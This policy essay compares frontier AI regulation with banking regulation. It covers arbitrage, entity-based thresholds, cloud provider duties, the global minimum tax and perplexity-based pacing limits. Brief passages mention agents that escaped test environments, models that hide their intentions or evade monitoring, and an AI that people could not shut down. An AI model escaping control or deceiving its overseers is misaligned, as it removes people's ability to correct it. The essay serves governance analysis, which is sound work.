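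Under consolidated supervision, one authority examines the combined accounts of an entire corporate group. A bank gains nothing by moving a loan to a subsidiary, because the loan still counts in the group's accounts. The home regulator supervises the whole group, the host regulator supervises the part in its own country, and the two share information. BCCI had arranged its business so that no regulator supervised the whole group.

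The best evidence that this measure works comes from the conduits. From 2010, American banks had to include most of them on their own balance sheets, and the market for the conduits' commercial paper never returned to its 2007 size. Investors had also lost confidence in the paper, so the rule was only part of the reason.

A country that hosts foreign banks is exposed if their home regulator is weak. The Icelandic bank Landsbanki took deposits from about 300,000 people in Britain through a branch that Iceland supervised. When the bank failed in October 2008, the British government had to compensate the depositors. A host country can protect itself by requiring foreign banks to run their local business through a local company. The Federal Reserve did this in 2014 for foreign banks with at least $50 billion of American assets outside their branches. Its rule also closed a loophole that Barclays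 and Deutsche Bank had used when they restructured their American holding companies to escape new capital requirements under the Dodd-Frank Act.

For AI, the closest proposal is to regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. The rules could then apply to all of the developer's frontier AI work, including how it protects secret algorithms, screens employees and uses models internally.

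They argue that a compute threshold forces regulators to settle awkward questions. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a regulated model invents a more efficient design, do the rules cover a cheap model built on it? A developer can exploit each answer to stay under the threshold. A threshold based on total spending raises fewer such questions. Regulators could also require disclosures at regular intervals, so they wouldn't have to decide whether an internal model that changes every day had become a "new" model.

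A spending trigger would also cover a lab that uses its models only in-house. Under the American state laws, such a lab could spend billions on research and still avoid the heavier duties because its revenue was below $500 million.

An obvious way around the rule is to split spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as banking law's tests of common control, and that splitting would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Their argument is convincing within one country but less so for a foreign affiliate whose books the regulator can't inspect. Bank regulators handle this by cooperating across borders, but AI regulators have no comparable arrangement yet.

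Dangerous capabilities may also spread to cheap models from companies far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules, but they admit they don't have a very good answer for everyone else.

### A simple limit beside a complex one

A bank that lowers its risk-weighted assets through clever classification still has to meet the leverage ratio. In a 2017 working paper for the European Central Bank, Grill, Lang and Smith estimated that a leverage ratio requirement leads banks with little capital to take somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital they must hold more than offsets this, so they become less likely to fail.

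Banks reduced the effect of this limit too. Where regulators measured the ratio on the last day of the quarter, some European banks cut back their short-term lending against securities for a few days. British regulators use averages over the quarter, which makes such brief cuts much less useful. In 2019 the Basel Committee told large international banks to disclose daily averages for this kind of lending.

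A bank has to meet both ratios, but under the American state laws a developer can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. To work as a backstop, the duties would have to apply to any developer that met at least one of several tests. The developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue | Dangerous capability in tests? | Covered if it must exceed both compute and revenue thresholds | Covered if any one test is enough |
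|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial lab | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab that uses its models only in-house | 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seller of small distilled models | 5 × 10^24 | $2 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up with a very efficient model | 2 × 10^25 | $10 million | Yes | No | Yes |

The revenue test would have to be limited to companies that train general-purpose models, or it would also cover companies in other industries, such as supermarket chains. Even then, a company with harmless models would have to comply, as the third row shows. Lighter duties for companies that meet only one test would reduce that burden.

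The EU comes closest to this design, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. Most other jurisdictions have no numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI in their rules, but only the EU and South Korea combine the definition with a numerical threshold.

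Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability test gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation. Using several tests largely solves this for big developers, because the law covers them whatever they find. The start-up in the last row would still have this incentive, so outside evaluators would have to test it.

### Market access in return for standards

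*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need to adopt minimum safety standards and show that it could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A developer that moved to an uncertified country to avoid regulation would therefore lose customers in member countries and could lose access to advanced chips.

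Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar the airlines of countries that don't. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

Governments often fail to enforce such agreements because punishing another country is costly and each would rather leave it to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should lose its own certificate if it doesn't apply the trade restrictions. They concede that if a key country then left, others could follow. Their import ban has also become harder to apply since 2023. Companies everywhere now use AI to write software, so a ban on products with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain could affect almost any product. A ban on selling access to the models themselves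 would be more practical.

### The global minimum tax

Countries have tried something similar with corporate tax. Since 2024, multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million have been supposed to pay at least 15 per cent tax in every country where they operate. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a tax haven and pays €5 million there. Ignoring some deductions for staff and buildings, it owes another €10 million. The haven can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group does business can.

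The group pays €15 million either way, so a haven that keeps its tax at 5 per cent only lets other governments collect the difference. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

Early evidence on the global minimum tax is encouraging. *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax* (OECD, 2026) compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it. It reports that the larger groups' tax rates rose in 2024, with no statistically significant fall in investment or employment. More than 60 countries and territories had adopted the rules, and the OECD estimated that they raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in the first year, as Thomas reported for Reuters. The OECD also expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by 23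 to 45 per cent, but this is a model estimate. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds that low-tax countries still compete through incentives and special regimes designed to fit the new rules.

In January 2026 negotiators agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of the global minimum tax (Bloomberg Government, *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*, 2026). The US Treasury had won the support of the other G7 countries in June 2025 by persuading Republicans in Congress to drop a "revenge tax" from a budget bill, according to Transport Topics.

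The exemption covers the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere. Milin and Georges note in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief from an American advocacy group, that a haven can still tax an American company's local profits up to 15 per cent. If it doesn't, only the weaker American minimum tax applies, and that tax is calculated on all foreign profits combined. Suppose a company earns $100 in each of two foreign countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. It would owe another $15 if a 15 per cent minimum applied to each country separately, but only $10 if the same rate applied to the combined $200. The countries will review the arrangement by 2029.

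This is a bad sign for AI certification, because the United States, which won the exemption, is also home to most frontier developers. But the local top-up taxes survived because they didn't need American consent, and an AI rule could work the same way. Before allowing a model to be sold, a country could require its developer to pass any safety test that the developer's home country hadn't already required. The home government would then have a reason to run the tests itself, to save its companies from dozens of foreign ones. No government has tried this with frontier AI. Such a rule also wouldn't cover models that developers never offer for sale, and a test at the point of sale comes too late to prevent an accident during training.

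### Duties on cloud providers and chip makers

A developer needs enormous numbers of chips wherever it is based. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that cloud providers keep AI models secure, record how much computing power their largest customers use, verify what those customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the hours of use and a typical utilisation rate. Very few customers rent enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, so each provider would have only a handful to check.

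A customer could split the training run among three providers so that none of them saw the total computing power used. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also record how fast a customer uses computing power, since each provider would still see that the customer had enough chips for a frontier run. Providers could share information as well.

Governments have long required banks to check their customers for money laundering, but the evidence on similar duties for suppliers of computing power comes mainly from export controls. Chinese developers got around the ban on buying chips by renting them. Moonshot expects much slower releases if it loses the rented chips too, which suggests that a duty on suppliers can have a large effect if it covers renting as well as buying.

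Heim and colleagues concede that if one country acts alone, cloud providers and their customers may move to places with lighter rules. They say the United States and its allies could respond by selling advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme, but that this could hurt American chip makers and would work only while the allies kept their technical lead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also proposes attaching safety conditions to chip exports and argues that the main obstacle is getting countries to adopt them, not the technology.

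The most important limit for frontier developers is that many own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Google trains on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a provider has a strong incentive to help the developer file false reports. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for cloud providers. These would help, but a regulator that must inspect the provider loses much of the advantage of using an intermediary.

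Cloud providers also can't tell which data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless they look at its code. Their records could reveal a large training run that a developer hadn't reported, but not whether the resulting model was safe.

### Rules that update themselves

Kaal writes in *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry* that rules written after a crisis are usually designed for that crisis. Kaal suggests adding elements that adjust as conditions change, to soften the swings between strict and loose regulation that Coffee describes. One example is contingent capital, a type of bank debt that turns into shares or becomes worthless when the bank's capital falls below a set level.

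Contingent capital bonds, which are meant to absorb losses automatically when a bank's capital ratio falls to a set level, failed to do so in their biggest test. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, its latest reported ratio was about twice that level, and the Swiss regulator had to order the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds. An automatic AI rule would have the same problem if it relied on figures that developers report themselves.

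Scheduled reviews are less ambitious. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. If an annual review reliably closed gaps, T would be little more than a year, so the invented developer that needed three years of savings to recover the cost of moving abroad would not move.

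Frequent reviews also give lobbyists regular chances to loosen a rule. A legislature could prevent this by fixing a formula in advance, but the formula may become outdated. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^25 within a year to keep covering equally capable models. After a few years of such reductions, it would cover many small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold partly because it would need fewer updates.

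A general anti-avoidance clause can also deal with unforeseen loopholes by letting courts look at the substance of a deal instead of its legal form. Since 2010, American tax law has required any transaction subject to this test to change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way and have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. A similar test for conduits would have depended on who would lose money if the loans went bad.

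The evidence from tax is mixed. *More Is Not Always Better*, by Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, assesses the EU's measures against tax avoidance since 2015, which go well beyond general clauses. It concludes that they reduced particular kinds of profit shifting, but that the extra revenue seems small compared with the added complexity and cost.

An AI law could treat a small distilled model as part of the larger project behind it if the developer had split the work mainly to stay below a threshold. Companies would object that they couldn't know in advance what was legal. The objection has some merit, because efficient models like DeepSeek's have obvious uses apart from avoiding rules. Regulators could issue advance rulings before training starts, as tax authorities do for planned transactions. But the rule would catch only the most blatant schemes, because in other cases a good lawyer can usually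 find another reason for splitting the work.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A rule can also let one company leave another to make a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The developer first chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can then add to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, revenue equals that level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

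If the two companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, and the final level is 0.50. If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49 and the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.49 at a cost of about 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a tiny profit and goes ahead. The developer gets 0.245 for doing nothing, which is more than it earned without regulation.

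| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

The loss here is only 0.01, but by the same arithmetic any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and safety could fall by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't make the product less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, there is some weak rule for the specialist alone that backfires. In the last column, both companies earn more than they would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest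 that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

These results depend on the assumptions that the developer moves first, each improvement in safety costs more than the last, and penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. In the model, neither company can move abroad, although either can abandon the product. Most importantly, customers pay more for a safer product. If they didn't, the developer in the simple version would have no reason to invest in safety without regulation, so a rule for the specialist couldn't reduce the developer's effort. Laufer and colleagues did not test the model against real companies.

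The EU may have created a similar situation. Under its guidelines, if a developer has excluded a model from the European market, the duties fall only on the company that builds that model into a European product.

### Do countries apply the standards they agree on?

Many of these measures work better when countries adopt them together, but a country can sign up to a common standard and then apply it loosely. In 2012 the Basel Committee began sending teams of experts from other members to compare each country's bank rules with the agreed text. The teams award one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Several countries, including Brazil, China and Switzerland, corrected some of their rules during their reviews.

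In December 2014 the committee rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One of the main problems was that the EU had exempted many derivatives trades with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption anyway. The committee could publish a bad grade, but it could not fine a member or exclude its banks from foreign markets.

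Even identical rules can produce different results, which reviewers would miss if they compared only the legal texts. In 2013 the committee asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates varied so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported anything from about 8 to 12 per cent by using another bank's estimates.

An AI version of the Basel reviews could begin with California, New York and Illinois, whose laws use nearly the same definitions. Reviewers could compare how strictly each state enforces its law, and have several evaluators test the same model to see whether their results agree. Judging by the Basel reviews, a published grade would be enough to get accidental gaps fixed. A government that had left a gap on purpose to help its own companies would probably ignore the grade unless other countries also restricted those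 companies' access to their markets.

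## Where does the comparison with banking fail?

The Basel reviewers could grade a country's rules because banks everywhere measure their capital in money. AI regulators have no comparable unit. AI developers also differ from banks in several other ways that affect how easily they could escape a rule and how quickly governments could respond.

### What a company can move in a day

A bank can move a swap from New York to London by naming a different subsidiary on the contract. It doesn't have to move anything physical, which is why places as small as the Cayman Islands could become banking centres. Hosting frontier training, however, takes about as much electricity as a city uses, and hundreds of thousands of chips.

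*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a world divided into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Few countries could host a frontier training run, so training is harder to move than a bank's contracts. A handful of governments could therefore cover most of the suitable sites by agreeing on common rules.

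Finished models are more like bank deposits, because they are easy to move abroad. A developer could train a model under strict rules and then copy the weights to a data centre in the Compute South for its own staff to use. The banking record is therefore a better guide to rules on internal use than to rules on training.

### Who can cut a company off?

Banks depend on the state every day. They settle payments through the central bank and borrow from it during a panic, and deposit insurance stops their customers from withdrawing their money at the first rumour of trouble. A bank that loses this support may not last a week, so supervisors seldom have to threaten to withdraw it.

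AI developers depend on chips, cloud capacity, capital and access to large markets, and they buy most of these from private companies, so a government has to put pressure on them through their suppliers or customers. The United States can do this with chips, and it could probably also stop a developer from leaving the country, so its power over a Californian developer is at least as strong as its power over a bank. Most other governments have much less power over developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, raises the concern that Britain's limited market could expose it to "regulatory flight". Arbitrage is therefore harder for AI developers than for banks where the American government wants to prevent it, and easier almost everywhere else.

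Control over computing power also weakens once a model is finished. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that checks on training involve a few large, identifiable customers with long jobs, while checks on use must cover huge numbers of small, often automated requests. It also cites an argument that efficient models with public weights have made control through cloud providers partly obsolete.

### A handful of companies

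The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Training runs have probably become more frequent since then, but a regulator could still know every frontier developer by name.

Close supervision would also require few staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied from the inside how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would take about 13 person-years annually. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency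 had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan alone.

METR had to accept Anthropic's terms, however. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret too, but examiners don't need an invitation, and they can order a bank to change what it does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its own risk staff. That would be closer to bank supervision, though still voluntary.

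Because there are so few frontier developers, each one also has more bargaining power. A government would barely notice if one small bank left, and could easily dismiss the bank's warning that it might, but losing one of six frontier developers would be front-page news. Abiri reports that OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight.

The small number of developers also makes arbitrage harder to prove. Researchers who study banks have had hundreds of conduits and thousands of changes of regulator to compare. With only six developers, one suspicious move could easily be a coincidence, and no statistical method will show whether it was. So although regulators can monitor developers more easily than banks, they may be slower to act on what they find.

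### Perplexity as a unit

Bank capital has the advantage of being measured in the same unit as the losses it is meant to absorb. Researchers could compare German banks' predictions with actual defaults and state the shortfall in euros. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that AI developers adopt a common measure too.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

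loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens, and perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its loss falls to 0.69 and its perplexity to 2.

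Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most basic is that developers calculate it after pretraining, so it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The scores in this table are from Anthropic's own index of overall capability, as given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds the comparison between the losses of GPT-4o and o3.

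| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, which is better | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just beyond their level would have allowed nearly three years of progress.

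Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Such a model can be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot this trick, but probably not every subtler one, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

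The third drawback is the most familiar from banking. If a limit covered only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as American mortgage lending moved to shadow banks when capital rules covered only banks. Kaplan thinks this would be worse than simple evasion of the limit, because reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of teaching models to act against their developers' intentions. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws were targeting pretraining while companies were turning to other ways of improving their models.

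Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect outsiders would notice blatant gaming and developers could amend the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit lapsed.

Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures makes sense for the same reason that bank regulators use a leverage ratio alongside risk weights. But both bank ratios are calculated from amounts of money, whereas nobody knows how to weigh a greater ability to evade monitoring against a given fall in loss. Perplexity measures only capability, and a very capable model may be well controlled. Until there is an accepted measure of risk, avoiding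 the rules will be easier than in banking, and regulators will spend longer arguing about whether a developer has exceeded a threshold.

### Who bears the losses?

A government that supervises its banks lightly usually bears a good part of the losses when they fail. Ireland did so before 2008 and then spent about €64 billion rescuing its banks. Some losses do cross borders, as British depositors with Iceland's Landsbanki found. But a country that hosts a careless AI developer might bear very little of the harm, since people can misuse a model anywhere and a pathogen made with its help can spread to other countries.

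Suppose, using invented figures, that a country with 1 per cent of the world economy attracts a developer by offering light rules. The country gains $300 million a year, and the light rules add $10 billion a year to the world's expected losses. If losses fall in proportion to the size of each economy, the country bears $100 million of them and gains $200 million overall. If 80 per cent of the losses fell at home, as they might with a bank, it would bear $8 billion of them and have no reason to make the offer.

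This difference makes arbitrage easier, because small countries have more to gain from undercutting everyone else. It matters less for the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output and would bear about $2.5 billion of the same losses. Fortunately, the small countries with the strongest incentive to offer light rules mostly can't host a frontier training run.

### Can regulators wait for a disaster?

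The main repairs to bank regulation came after serious failures. The 2008 crisis cost millions of people their jobs, but governments survived it, had the money to limit the damage, and then wrote Basel III. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that people could no longer shut down, might leave no one able to write new rules. If AI harm can be that severe, governments can't rely on correcting rules after they fail and need adequate ones beforehand.

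Smaller incidents may give enough warning. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 did limited damage, but they led OpenAI to ask California for a stronger law and the European Commission to begin its first real enforcement against frontier developers. Even a near miss can prompt action. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

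But people can also learn the wrong lesson from a small failure. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, fourteen banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion and contained the damage. Two years later Congress exempted most swaps from regulation, including the kind that later ruined AIG.

Small incidents will probably warn regulators about hacking by AI agents, because agents will make many clumsy attempts before a disastrous one. But a model that hides its intentions well would leave no incident to investigate when it succeeded. Regulators would learn about such dangers more slowly than they do in banking, and might learn too late.

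### Two years of progress in one

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

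The fastest lasting response among the banking cases, the rule on swaps margin, took nearly three years. In that time, a developer working at 1.3 times the old pace would make about four years' worth of progress, at twice the pace about six, and at three times about nine. The Basel Accord also gave banks more than four years to comply, which is long enough for a frontier model to become obsolete.

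Researchers may be speeding up far more than the models are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
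2. Better methods need both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments isn't growing any faster, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to about 10.

Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, and calls this figure very uncertain. The figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. If the true figure is even half as large, the gap between firms and regulators that Kane described in banking is much wider in AI. A regulator can buy access to public models, but the developers use better ones that they haven't released.

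Rapid AI progress can also discourage developers from relocating. A developer that lost three months to a move would fall behind by as much progress as used to take six months. This favours avoiding rules in ways that don't interrupt research, such as keeping a model in-house, over moving staff or data centres.

Detection is slow too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date, despite having far better access than any government.

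### Aviation, medicines and nuclear exports

Banking has the most extensive record of companies escaping rules by rewriting contracts, so it remains the best guide to this kind of avoidance. Other industries are better comparisons for AI incidents, product releases and chips.

Aviation has a better way than banking of learning from small failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points to its mandatory safety incident reports, which companies and authorities share with one another. Large passenger jets also come from only a few manufacturers, and the 737 MAX shows the danger in that. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing do much of the certification work on the plane, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

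Medicines are a good model for rules that depend on sales. A drug company can run its trials abroad, but the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the results only if the trials met proper standards and its inspectors can check them, so the company gains little by choosing a lax country. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that frontier AI suits this kind of approval because developers build their models in similar stages, where a regulator could place checkpoints. But unlike a drug, which earns nothing until the company sells it, an AI model can benefit its developer through in-house use, which a regulator that controls only sales would miss. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in clinical trials.

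Nuclear controls are the closest match for chip controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which compare chip controls with controls on nuclear bomb material. Smugglers have used similar routes for chips and nuclear technology. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, for example, had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai for Libya.

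Nuclear inspectors do have a unit of measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and advances in physics don't reduce that amount. The computation needed for a given level of AI performance falls as methods improve, so a limit on chips becomes less effective over time, unlike a limit on plutonium.

The politics may be just as hard. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. The same work concludes that the leading AI powers are unlikely to reach a comparable agreement until they see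 a shared benefit in restraint.
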